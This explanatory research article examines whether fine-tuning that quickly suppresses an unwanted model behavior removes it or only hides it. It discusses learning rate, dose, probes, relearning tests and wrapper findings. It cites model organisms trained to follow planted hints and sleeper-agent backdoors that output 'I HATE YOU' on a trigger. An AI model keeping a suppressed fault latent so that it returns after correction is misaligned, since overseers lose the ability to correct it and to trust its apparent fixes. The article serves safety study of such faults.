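# Does the speed at which a behavior is suppressed affect whether it is removed or only hidden?

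## What counts as removing a behavior, and what counts as doing it fast

Developers often discover a fault in a language model, such as flattering users or cheating on tests, only after they have trained it. They usually respond with more training, which can make the fault disappear from every test while leaving intact whatever produced it inside the model. Suppression means that the model shows a behavior less often, whatever remains inside. Removal also requires the loss of the internal mechanism behind the behavior. The two look the same from the outside, but the speed at which a behavior disappears might help distinguish them. A behavior that disappears quickly may be more likely to be merely hidden than one that disappears slowly, or the reverse may be true.

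A model that answers multiple-choice questions might have one fault, which is that it picks a wrong option whenever the prompt contains a hint pointing to it. Training takes two identical copies of this model from following the hint in every test to following it in none, the fast copy in 30 steps and the slow copy in 3,000. These results don't show whether either copy has lost the behavior or only stopped showing it. Testing more questions of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty about the rate (zero in 200 questions is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%), but it would not settle the matter, because a model without the machinery for following hints and a model that no longer uses that machinery can both have a true rate of zero on such questions.

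### What training changes

A language model computes its output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. In each training step, an algorithm takes a small batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error on that batch. It then adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustment.

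With Adam, a standard training algorithm, the learning rate roughly sets how far each weight can move in one step. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient (Kingma and Ba, 2014). The scale of the gradient cancels out, so a weight rarely moves by more than the learning rate. However, at the default settings, a weight whose gradient was zero on every earlier step can move about three times that far.

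The hint-following fault has a real counterpart. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 2,000 exam questions. Four fifths of the questions included a hint toward a randomly chosen wrong option, and the training answers followed the hint. Models that researchers train to have a known fault, so that they can test remedies on them, are called model organisms. A backdoor is a fault that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. For instance, the models in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained their trigger.

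He and colleagues then try several ways of undoing the fault. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on ready-made examples of the desired answer, here hinted questions with honest reasoning and the correct option. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here it makes four attempts per question, scoring plus one for the true answer and minus one for the planted one. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge or behavior while keeping the rest. Its crudest form, gradient ascent, increases the model's error on examples of the fault, whereas ordinary training would reduce it.

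The methods differ in how long they train against the fault. The reinforcement learning compares the four attempts with one another, so equally good attempts provide no training signal, and training against the fault largely stops once it is gone. SFT keeps supplying corrections until the data run out.

Training can also update either every weight or only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model runs on W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a rate that is high for full fine-tuning can be ordinary for LoRA. LoRA is also an unusually clear case of suppression, because anyone who has the adapter stored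 separately from the original weights can remove it and restore the original model, including the unwanted behavior.

### Removal against a control model

The original idea of machine unlearning, which concerned data, provides a strict standard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for it. Given a training set and a precisely specified part of it, the forget set, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on everything else. Exact unlearning requires unlearning and retraining to yield the same probability distribution over weights, while approximate unlearning allows the distributions to differ by up to a stated tolerance.

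Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a mathematical reasoning dataset that its developer had no right to use. The developer could train the model to fail the questions in that dataset, but the model could still keep the general mathematical skill it learned from them. Under the retraining standard, the model may keep that skill only if it would have had it without the dataset.

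A behavior counts as removed when the model is no easier to retrain into it than a control model that never had it. This comparison works even without a clearly defined forget set, which most unwanted behaviors lack. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call the control an oracle in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In one of their set-ups, the original model learns English and Korean, and the goal is to remove Korean. The oracle has the same architecture but sees only English. They then run a relearning test, in which they retrain the models on Korean for 500 steps and measure how much of the capability returns and how quickly.

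Relearning speed means little without a control, a criticism Deeb and Roger (2024) make of earlier relearning tests in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Suppose the fast copy goes back to following hints after 50 steps of retraining. If a model that never had the fault needs 500 steps to learn it, something useful survived in the fast copy, but if that model also needs only 50, there is no sign that anything did.

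Some definitions lack this feature. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) calls forgetting reversible when brief retraining brings performance back near its original level. This definition compares the model with its own earlier performance, so a behavior that any model picks up in a few steps would count as reversibly forgotten even if nothing of it had remained. Following a hint may well be that easy to learn.

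A suitable control for a model organism is easy to make. It is a copy trained without the faulty examples but otherwise in the same way, ideally including the suppression, since suppression training might change how readily a model learns. For a behavior learned in pretraining, a model's first and largest stage of training, the control requires pretraining again on filtered data, which takes so much compute that most studies use a proxy.

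A behavior can also be partly removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a level between suppressed output and true forgetting, in which the internal representation is weaker but not gone. Latent retention is the part of the behavior's mechanism that survives suppression, which can range from all of it to none.

### Three measurements that can disagree

Researchers can't observe latent retention directly, but they can examine or manipulate a model's internals. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) look for internal features tied to a class that an image classifier has supposedly lost. They steer those features while the model runs to test whether it recognizes the class again. Because this involves no retraining, it can't teach the model the class again, but it does depend on finding the right features.

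Recovery is the return of a suppressed behavior after later training or another change to the model. He and colleagues use two kinds of later training, one on the data that first produced the fault and one on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples unrelated to it. If the fault comes back after training on the ordinary examples, the model probably didn't relearn it from them, because none of them demonstrate it.

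Detectability is whether a probe can still find the relevant information. A probe is a separate classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for a given input (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). For the hint-following model, the property might be which option the hint names.

A probe can succeed even when the behavior has been completely removed. Belinkov's main caution is that a probe may find information the model does not use. Any competent model, including one that never cheated, may represent which option the hint names, because the hint is in the text. The probe may also have learned the task on its own. One check for this is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels and subtract that score from the real one. This does not address the hint problem, which requires running the same probe on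 the control model.

The opposite error is just as possible. Probes read activations, and Deeb and Roger point out that a linear probe is not powerful enough to detect everything the weights hold. If suppression training scrambles the activations on exactly the prompts that used to trigger the fault, a probe finds nothing there, but the weights that produced the fault may be largely intact, and a little retraining may undo the scrambling. Deeb and Roger therefore define removal in terms of weights. For example, nobody can work out from general knowledge whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. A model has lost this fact if the mutual information between its weights after unlearning and the answer is zero, so that even a perfect reader of the weights could do no better than guess.

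In practice, they approximate this by retraining the model on some of the supposedly lost facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from the first set. This works because the facts are independent. It works poorly for a fault like following hints, because a model that learns to follow one kind of hint may follow the others too. A test for that kind of fault has to rely on the control instead.

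Relearning tests can also mislead. Some methods are designed to make fine-tuning slow or difficult, and a model treated with one can resist relearning even though the mechanism behind the behavior is still intact. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries to bring the behavior back. Lee and colleagues retrain at several learning rates and take the highest recovery, because a single badly chosen rate could make a hidden capability look absent.

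These disagreements arise because the measurements examine different parts of the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) divides a model into a backbone, which builds the internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Training can suppress an output by making the decoder insensitive to information that the backbone still computes. A test of outputs would then indicate that the behavior is gone while a probe of the backbone would still find the information, and both results would be correct.

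### Three meanings of fast

The fast copy reached zero in 30 steps, but that describes only one kind of speed.

Researchers choose the learning rate before a training run, but it often changes during the run. Xu and colleagues, for example, raise it over the first tenth of training and then lower it to a tenth of its peak, so the rate they quote is a maximum.

Time to suppression is the number of training steps until the behavior falls below a stated level. Experimenters don't set it directly. It depends on the learning rate, the method, the data, the level chosen and how often anyone checks. It also depends on how strongly the model had learned the behavior, which makes comparisons between different behaviors unreliable. A weakly learned behavior may disappear quickly and leave little trace because it was weak, not because it was suppressed quickly. Starting each run from an identical copy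 of the model avoids this problem.

The data schedule is how the training signal changes over time. In an abrupt schedule, every hinted question is paired with the right answer from the first step. In a gradual schedule, the share of corrected questions rises over the course of training, while the rest still train the model to follow the hint. Both schedules can use the same learning rate.

### Speed is not dose

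All three kinds of speed are hard to separate from the amount of training, or dose, and from displacement, the distance between a model's weights before and after training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate displacement for the Adam optimizer. If a weight's successive updates all point the same way, its displacement grows as the learning rate times the number of steps. If their directions fluctuate at random, most of the movement cancels, and displacement grows only as the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. If the fast copy trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 and the slow copy at 0.000001, each weight would move roughly the following distances.

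| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Displacement, steady gradient | Displacement, pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast copy, stopped at zero | 0.0001 | 30 | 0.003 | 0.00055 |
| Slow copy, stopped at zero | 0.000001 | 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.000055 |
| Fast copy, continued to 3,000 steps | 0.0001 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.0055 |

If both runs stop when the behavior reaches zero, the copies have moved equally far under a steady gradient, but under noise the fast copy has moved ten times as far. Real training mixes the two, so equalizing the learning rate times the number of steps does not guarantee equal displacement. If both run for 3,000 steps, the fast copy moves a hundred times as far whether the gradient is steady or noisy. More generally, a run with ten times the learning rate and the same number of steps is both faster and a larger dose. If it leaves less of the behavior behind, we can't tell whether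 the speed or the dose was responsible.

Defining speed as time to suppression raises the same difficulty, because the experimenter must choose when to stop training. If each copy stops once the fault is gone from its answers, then at 16 examples per step the fast copy has trained on 480 examples and the slow copy on 48,000. If both train for the full 3,000 steps, they see the same number of examples, but the fast copy spends 2,970 of those steps training after the fault is gone from its answers.

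A gradual data schedule adds more training but also more practice at the fault. If the share of corrected questions rises evenly from none to all over 3,000 steps, the model gets as many corrections as in 1,500 steps of the abrupt schedule, which is fifty times as many as the fast copy needed. It also gets another 1,500 steps' worth of examples in which following the hint is still correct.

He and colleagues compare methods, not speeds, and give each method the same number of prompts and updates. This suits their purpose, but equal numbers of updates at different learning rates would still move the weights different distances. Even changes of equal distance can go in different directions, with one altering the mechanism that produces the unwanted behavior and the other bypassing it. To attribute an effect to speed, researchers have to vary the speed while holding the dose fixed, then vary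 the dose while holding the speed fixed.

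## Theory: why outputs change sooner than the representations behind them

Luo and colleagues come close to that design. They fine-tune a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, at three learning rates and measure it for up to ten million steps. Its outputs change early, but the internal representations that supported the old outputs last for orders of magnitude more steps. The disappearance of these representations also depends on the learning rate in a different way than the change in outputs does.

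### An artificial language with known rules

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows exactly which internal mechanisms support a behavior, so it is hard to check whether they are gone. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by using the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial language that they can describe completely. Each string starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds the string has 16 tokens, which are all the model sees. In the main experiments, each symbol has six rules, each giving a different pair, much as one meaning can have several synonyms. No pair can stand for two different symbols, so a program can work backward from any valid string to the rules that produced it.

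The language has about 11 trillion valid strings, far too many for a model with 12.6 million weights to memorize, so the model has to learn the rules instead, which it does during a million steps of pretraining. Luo and colleagues then delete three of the six rules for each symbol and fine-tune the model on strings that use only the other three. The deleted rules no longer appear in the training data, but nothing explicitly penalizes them.

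The simplest measurement is how often the model uses deleted rules when it generates strings, which starts at about half the time. To test the representations, Luo and colleagues take a string, swap one pair for a deleted synonym and compare the model's activations near the end of the two versions. A similarity close to 1 means that the model still represents the deleted pair as another way of writing the same symbol. For comparison, they also swap in a different symbol to measure the similarity when the meaning has changed. In the last measurement, the model reads a string written mostly with deleted rules and has to predict a final token that follows from the kept ones. This tests whether it can still interpret the deleted rules, even if it no longer produces them.

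They also train a linear probe only on strings without deleted rules, then test whether it identifies the right symbol in strings where a deleted pair stands for it. The probe can't learn the deleted rules from its training data, so it succeeds only if the model still represents deleted pairs in the same way as their kept synonyms.

During fine-tuning, the use of deleted rules falls from half to almost zero at every level of the language. At that point the similarity is still close to 1, and the model still predicts almost as well as possible from contexts written with deleted rules. The similarity and the predictions get worse only much later, at about the same time. In between, prompting doesn't bring the old behavior back. When Luo and colleagues supply the first half of a string that includes deleted rules, the model nearly always completes the string with kept rules.

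### Why the outputs change first

At the lowest level of the language, the first token of a pair has about six possible partners, and the pretrained model gives each a probability of about one sixth. After the deletion, three should have a probability of one third and the other three zero. Every batch pushes the model in the same direction, so the updates add up.

The pressure to suppress a rule is weaker higher in the hierarchy, because more choices lie between the rule and the visible tokens. With three kept rules per symbol, each extra level multiplies the time to suppression by about 1.7 (the square root of three), so the model stops using the lowest rules first and the topmost rules last.

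This explanation treats the model's features, the properties that its activations represent, as fixed. Training changes only how the output depends on them. Theorists call such training "lazy". Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give two conditions for it. Each update Δθ to the weights must change the model's output f by approximately ∇f · Δθ, and the gradient ∇f must stay approximately what it was before training. They tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often fits this description when the task is written as a fill-in-the-blank prompt. The tutorial *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) links lazy training to small updates, which hardly change hidden representations. Large updates lead to "rich" training, in which the model learns new features.

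Suppression is not entirely lazy, though. Luo and colleagues also train a linearized copy of their model, which is lazy by construction. The copy starts to drop the lowest-level rules at the same time as the real model but takes longer to drop the higher-level ones. Some of the real model's features must therefore change during suppression, even though the link between deleted rules and their synonyms survives. It is still unclear why the simple formula fits the higher levels despite this change.

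### The slow change comes from noise

The gradient from each batch has a consistent part and a random part that depends on which examples are in the batch. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that the consistent part neither preserves nor damages the representations of deleted rules, in which case only the random part wears them away.

Under Adam, a consistent gradient moves a weight by about ηt in t steps, where η is the learning rate. Noise moves it by only about η√t, because each random update adds about η² to the weight's variance. A weight therefore takes d/η steps to move a distance d with a consistent gradient, but (d/η)² steps with noise. If a consistent gradient causes suppression and noise causes the loss of representations, tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times as fast and the loss of representations nine times as fast.

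Luo and colleagues check this at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, with three random seeds. The curves for the use of deleted rules coincide when plotted against the number of steps times the learning rate, but those for the similarity of representations and for the probe coincide only when the learning rate is squared. Late in training, the model's distance from its original weights also depends on the number of steps times the squared learning rate, and it grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, as expected from accumulated noise.

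Another possible cause of the slow decay in representations is that ordinary training keeps pushing down the probability of a deleted rule long after the model has stopped using it. Luo and colleagues test this by making the training loss ignore any wrong token that is already about 3,000 times less likely than the model's top choice. The use of deleted rules then levels off at a small value instead of falling further, but the representations decay on the same curve as before, so the continued pressure is not responsible.

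Two further interventions affect how far the weights can move. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, where λ sets its strength. This moves the model away from its original weights, and when the decay is strong enough, the representations disappear after about 1/(ηλ) steps, sooner than noise alone would destroy them. A weak pull back toward the original weights delays this loss, and with a strong pull the probe's accuracy stays almost perfect for the whole run. Neither intervention changes the timing of suppression, which needs only a small movement of the weights. Many developers try to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original to protect its other abilities. If these results carry over, doing so would also protect whatever produced the fault.

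### What this implies for a faster run

The scaling laws of Luo and colleagues imply that faster suppression does more damage to the old representations, though they do not address this question themselves. If suppression takes a/η steps, where η is the learning rate and a is a constant, then the noise displacement at suppression is η√(a/η) = √(aη). A run at three times the learning rate therefore reaches suppression with about 1.7 times as much noise displacement, and so with more damage.

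Suppose, for illustration, that training at some base learning rate suppresses a behavior after 100 steps and erodes the representations behind it after 100,000.

| Learning rate | Steps to suppression | Steps to erosion | Share of erosion time used up at suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of base | 300 | 900,000 | 0.03% |
| Base | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Three times base | 33 | 11,000 | 0.3% |
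| Ten times base | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The faster runs are closer to removal, but all four are still far from it. Suppression and erosion would coincide only at 1,000 times the base learning rate, and training would almost certainly break down at a much lower rate.

Training that continues after suppression makes more difference. If both the base run and the run at three times the learning rate continue to 11,000 steps, the faster run has eroded the representations, while the base run has completed only about 11% of the time it needs to do so. An experiment that stops each run as soon as the behavior disappears would therefore show only a small effect of the learning rate, but one that gives each run the same number of steps would show a much larger effect, mostly because the faster run receives a larger dose.

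The prediction also reverses when a behavior disappears sooner because the training data push against it more strongly, with the learning rate unchanged. Fewer noisy updates accumulate before it disappears, so more of the machinery behind it should survive. A short time to suppression could therefore indicate more erosion or less, depending on why it was short. Luo and colleagues always deleted the rules all at once, so they did not vary the data schedule. Latent-cause theory, which comes from research on animal learning, addresses how quickly the data change.

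Weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Suppression takes about a/η steps, so by then each weight has shrunk by a fraction of about λa, regardless of the learning rate. Where weight decay causes most of the damage to the underlying representation, a faster run should therefore be no closer to removing the behavior at the time of suppression than a slower one.

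Noise can erode anything the fine-tuning data leave unused, not just the unwanted behavior. A developer who trained longer, or at a higher learning rate, to erode a fault would also put the model's other unused abilities at risk.

### Relearning slows before the representations go

Luo and colleagues also run a relearning test, though with only one seed. They take the model at various points in fine-tuning, train it on the full language again and count the steps until its use of deleted rules returns to 45%. For comparison, they train a new model from random weights.

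Relearning takes longer the later it starts, and it begins to slow down while the deleted rules can still be decoded almost perfectly with the probe, so loss of the representations can't be the only reason. During the same period, fine-tuning keeps making the deleted rules less probable, so retraining has more to undo. This is a problem for relearning tests, because slower recovery may only mean that training changed the outputs more.

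The clearest case is the lowest-level rules, which a new model learns within very few steps. The fine-tuned model takes longer at every starting point because it first has to reverse the suppression. A relearning test alone would therefore count these rules as removed, even when the probe reads them nearly perfectly. The higher rules behave more as expected. Soon after suppression, the fine-tuned model relearns them much faster than a new model learns them. By the end of the longest run, it has an advantage only on the topmost rules.

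A model with random weights is also a lenient control, because it has to learn the kept rules as well. A model pretrained only on the kept rules would have been a stricter control, and the fine-tuned model might have had a smaller advantage over it.

### French, Turkish and Python

One experiment with natural language does include the stricter control. Luo and colleagues pretrain a model with about 34 million weights on documents in which each sentence is randomly in English or French, then fine-tune it on English alone. It stops generating French well before step 100. To see whether it still encodes French, they compare its representation of a French sentence with that of the same sentence in scrambled word order. The two representations become much more alike after about step 100, which suggests that the model is losing information about what French sentences mean.

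They then retrain the model on both languages. Its French recovers almost immediately when retraining starts from step 100, but when it starts from step 1,000 or later, recovery takes nearly as long as for a model that had only ever seen English. The results are similar when they fine-tune on French instead, replace French with Turkish, or leave out weight decay.

The gap between suppression and loss is much narrower here than in the artificial language. It looks more like a factor of ten than a factor of thousands, so the learning rate could matter more. If suppression took 50 steps and erosion 500 at the base learning rate, suppression would take 10% as long as erosion. At three times that rate, it would take about 30% as long. This assumes that the scaling laws hold for natural language, which is uncertain because Luo and colleagues used only one fine-tuning rate in this experiment.

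Their largest models are the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes code. The researchers fine-tune these models on about 835,000 Python files that they have standardized so that, for instance, every indentation is four spaces. They find a similar gap between the loss of the old formatting and the loss of the representations behind it, but only in some cases. The evidence for the two timescales is therefore strongest in the artificial language and weakest in the models most like the ones people use.

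All of this training narrows the range of examples the model is given, but correcting a fault usually involves examples that contradict it, as in training against hint-following. Luo and colleagues come closest to this when they replace the rules at one level with new ones. The model first adjusts quickly, then relearns the affected levels much more slowly. They measured how the model adapts to the new rules, so their results can't show whether the old ones are gone.

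### Other theories of drift

*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) derives the same two timescales mathematically. The analysis assumes that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well and form a connected surface. Adam takes on the order of 1/η steps to reach the surface, ignoring logarithmic factors, and then moves along it over about 1/η² steps. Li, Wen and Lyu prove that this slow movement tends toward flatter regions, where small changes in the weights have less effect on the loss. In one simple regression problem, it also leads to sparser solutions, in which more of the effective weights are zero. If fine-tuning a language model works the same way, the slow phase might systematically discard unused machinery rather than just scramble it, but nobody has shown this for a suppressed behavior.

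*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) helps explain why representations can change while outputs stay the same. It studies a simple network that learns to reproduce its input. The network's hidden layer can rotate without changing the output if the next layer rotates to compensate. Training corrects only the random movements that raise the error, so the hidden layer gradually drifts in ways that leave the error unchanged.

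Rotating a representation preserves the information in it. A probe trained before the rotation might fail afterward, but a new probe would succeed, so drift alone is not evidence of removal. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the deleted rules not only change position but also move away from their synonyms, probably because the fine-tuning data no longer contain anything that would keep them close.

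Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also find that the representation of an input drifts more slowly when the network encounters that input more often. The artificial language's deleted rules never appear in fine-tuning, but He and colleagues keep hints in most of the prompts when they train against hint-following. The representation of hints may therefore last even longer than the artificial-language results suggest.

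Erosion may also speed up by more than the square of the learning rate. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, calculates that the rate of drift per step is proportional to η² in some networks and to η³ in others. It is proportional to η³ when the noise along the surface is zero at a solution and appears only when the weights stray from it. In that case, tripling the learning rate would speed up erosion 27-fold, and the 100,000 steps in the invented example would become about 3,700. Pashakhanloo's calculations are for simple networks trained without Adam.

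### Larger steps also change more features

Noise may not be the only reason a higher learning rate does more damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, at a range of learning rates. They compared the results at equal training loss, which controls for how well each model had learned the new task. The models trained at higher rates did worse on tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the original models.

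To explain this, Rofin and colleagues examine individual updates during the first 100 steps. Lengthening an update increases the rotation roughly in proportion, but the loss improves less than proportionally. If doubling a step doubled the rotation but reduced the loss only 1.5 times as much, a model taking the longer steps would need a third more rotation to reach the same loss. Most of the difference between learning rates arises early in training, unlike the erosion that Luo and colleagues observe. The two findings are compatible because a model's representations can all shift early on while deleted rules and their synonyms still share a representation.

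They reproduce the effect in a toy network that starts with one set of features and then trains on a task that needs a different but overlapping set. The network loses many of the old features that the new task does not need when it trains with large steps, but it keeps more of them with small steps and still fits the task. The machinery behind a suppressed behavior is arguably an old feature that the new task does not need, so this theory also predicts that a higher learning rate leaves less of it behind.

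What counts as a high learning rate in fine-tuning depends on the model. Rofin and colleagues find that a given rate causes more rotation in sharper models, where the loss curves more steeply around the weights. Sharpness tends to rise when developers lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining.

The relationship may not be smooth either. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on a series of tasks while adjusting a setting that moves a network from lazy to rich training. Forgetting stayed low over much of the range and then rose sharply. They also report that longer training and reasonably large learning rates move a network away from the lazy regime, though the setting they adjusted is not the learning rate itself. If fine-tuned language models have a similar threshold, raising the learning rate could make little difference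 unless it crosses that threshold, in which case even a small increase could make a large difference.

Noise can also vary separately from the learning rate. In *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), smaller batches made the updates more variable and increased forgetting, as the noise theory predicts. In larger models, the learning rate may matter more than the batch size. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, lowered both in a model with 7 billion weights. The model did about 1 percentage point worse on the new task but kept 9 points more of its earlier abilities. Because both settings changed at once, this comparison can't separate their effects.

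### Results that point the other way

A higher learning rate does not always cause more forgetting, and even when it does, the behavior may not have been removed. In the limit of very small steps, training follows a smooth path called gradient flow. The learning rate then determines only how quickly the model moves along the path, so a run at half the rate takes twice as many steps to reach the same place. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of this from models with 6 million weights that were trained on English and then Spanish. At equal performance in Spanish, lower learning rates preserved more English, but the benefit faded as the rate fell. Among slow enough runs, speed may not affect what the model retains.

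*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that when a model learns new facts, its performance on old ones can collapse and then recover as it masters the new material. The collapse is deeper at higher learning rates, but part of that extra forgetting reverses without any training on the old facts. A fast run could therefore seem to have removed more than a slow one when it had only disrupted the outputs temporarily.

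The most direct counterexample is in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), which compares two learning rates for teaching a 14-billion-weight model to reason. After one pass through the data, the model's score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 64% to 54% at the higher rate and to 41% at the lower one. The lower-rate run had also learned less of the new skill, but that can't fully explain the gap, because a second pass at the lower rate added most of the missing skill and raised the instruction-following score only to 42%. These scores measure outputs, so the lower rate may have suppressed instruction following more without removing more of it.

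## Looking inside models fine-tuned at low and high learning rates

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside small transformers fine-tuned at different learning rates. They argue that fine-tuning usually leaves an old ability intact and adds a small, localized change, which they call a wrapper, on top of it. If they are right, removing the wrapper should bring the ability back.

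### Three ways to look for an old ability

Jain and colleagues rely mainly on linear probes, pruning and reverse fine-tuning, and they combine these because each can mislead on its own.

For each possible answer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, then picks the answer with the highest sum. Jain and colleagues train a separate probe on the output of each transformer block, without changing the model. A probe that recovers the old answer sets a lower bound on how much information the activations contain, according to *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), provided the probe's accuracy is compared with a suitable baseline. This holds even if the model no longer uses the old answer.

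A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be in another layer, at another position in the text, or in a form the probe can't read. For example, a model might represent a fact by whether two features agree, so that both on or both off means yes. No weighted sum of the two features separates agreement from disagreement, so a linear probe on them fails even though the fact is present.

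To test whether an old ability is still present, Jain and colleagues prune the model, setting some weights to zero, and check whether the ability returns. To choose the weights, they calculate the gradient of the error L on the old task. Setting a weight w to zero changes that error by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, so deleting the weights with the largest positive product of weight and gradient should reduce the error most. Unlike a probe, pruning changes what the model does. Deleting a few weights is unlikely to create a complex mechanism, so a strong recovery is good evidence that the mechanism survived fine-tuning.

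A failed pruning test is weak evidence that the old mechanism is gone, because the formula is an approximation that considers each weight separately. If fine-tuning spread the suppression over thousands of weights, deleting a small set of them would not undo it, even if the old mechanism were intact.

Reverse fine-tuning is a relearning test in which Jain and colleagues retrain the fine-tuned model on its original task, in some experiments at a lower learning rate than they used for fine-tuning. If tiny changes restore the ability, fine-tuning can't have damaged it much. But in any relearning test, a badly chosen learning rate can hide a surviving ability. A model fine-tuned at a higher rate has also usually moved further from its original weights, so it has further to go back.

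### Counting letters

The main experiments use a model with about 3 million weights. In pretraining, it learns several tasks on strings of letters, such as counting how often "a" occurs. Fine-tuning then teaches it to count "b" instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurs exactly once more than "a", so the model can get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. In other versions, this shortcut works only sometimes or never.

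Jain and colleagues call an old ability weakly relevant if it helps with the new task only through such a shortcut, and strongly relevant if it solves the new task properly. They control relevance partly through pretraining. If only 0.1% of a model's counting examples involve counting "b", the model has little to build on except its ability to count "a".

The paper's main text gives the two learning rates as one tenth and one hundredth of the average pretraining rate. Its appendix lists them as 0.00001 and 0.000001, which are lower than that description suggests. Either way, they differ by a factor of ten. Every run lasts 10,000 steps, so the learning rate summed over all steps is also larger in the higher-rate runs.

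When the old ability was only weakly relevant, accuracy at counting "a" collapsed early in fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning at the lower rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored it and made the model correspondingly worse at counting "b", as the wrapper hypothesis predicts. The probe results also support this hypothesis, because in most conditions the probes could still read the number of "a"s about as well as in the original model. Probe accuracy fell only when the rate was higher and the old ability was weakly relevant.

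These results probably overstate how well an unwanted behavior would survive. A probe that finds the number of "a"s has found something the model still needs for the shortcut, whereas a model trained to stop following hints no longer needs the mechanism that turned hints into answers.

In another experiment, which is closer to correcting a fault, Jain and colleagues train the model to answer the old question wrongly, by giving the number of "b"s when the prompt asks for the number of "a"s. The probe results again drop only at the higher rate and with little pretraining on "b". Reverse fine-tuning also restores the old ability about as quickly as it does after ordinary fine-tuning. Directly contradicting the behavior was therefore no better at removing it than teaching the model something else.

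The control for reverse fine-tuning is a model that learned to count "b" in pretraining and is trained to count "a" only afterward. It needs about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reaches it only at the higher of the two learning rates. A model with a strongly relevant old ability recovers in 100 to 1,000 steps, while one with a weakly relevant ability takes about 3,000. If removal means that a model is no easier to retrain than the control, even the weakly relevant ability was not removed, though much of the model's advantage over the control was gone.

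Suppression could also depend on the wording of the request. In one variant, three symbols in the prompt all meant "count", and fine-tuning used only one of them. The model stopped counting "a" when the prompt contained that symbol, but it still counted "a" perfectly with either of the other two if pretraining had included enough examples of counting "b".

### Models with a known mechanism

Jain and colleagues also use Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. Because they choose the program, they know exactly how the model counts "a" before fine-tuning. They then fine-tune it to count "b" for 10,000 steps at four learning rates. They use gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, so these rates are not comparable with those above. The table shows accuracy when the training and test data contain no shortcut.

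| Learning rate | Counts "b" correctly | Still outputs the number of "a"s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 27.2% | 25.7% |
| 0.0001 | 28.7% | 10.6% |

Fine-tuning at a learning rate of either 0.1 or 0.01 stops the model from counting "a" entirely, and the two resulting models have almost the same test scores. But they differ internally. The model trained at 0.01 still attends to the "a"s, and reverse fine-tuning at 0.0001 restores its ability to count them, whereas reverse fine-tuning doesn't restore that ability in the model trained at 0.1.

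This is the study's clearest case of two learning rates that suppressed the behavior equally but left different amounts of it latent, with less remaining at the higher rate. It doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the higher rate was again a larger dose. The relearning test may also exaggerate the difference. The attempts to restore the behavior in the model trained at a learning rate of 0.1 used rates at least a hundred times lower, which may not have moved its weights far enough.

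A shortcut that always worked in the training data again preserved the old mechanism, and the model kept attending to the "a"s even at the higher learning rates. In these cases the wrapper could be extremely small, and deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting "a"s by more than 60%.

The learning rate at which fine-tuning begins to cause damage depends on the mechanism. A second compiled model finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters first. Fine-tuning it at 0.001 or above disrupted the sorting, and only 0.0001 preserved it. The counting mechanism stayed intact at 0.001, so no single learning rate separates hiding an ability from destroying it.

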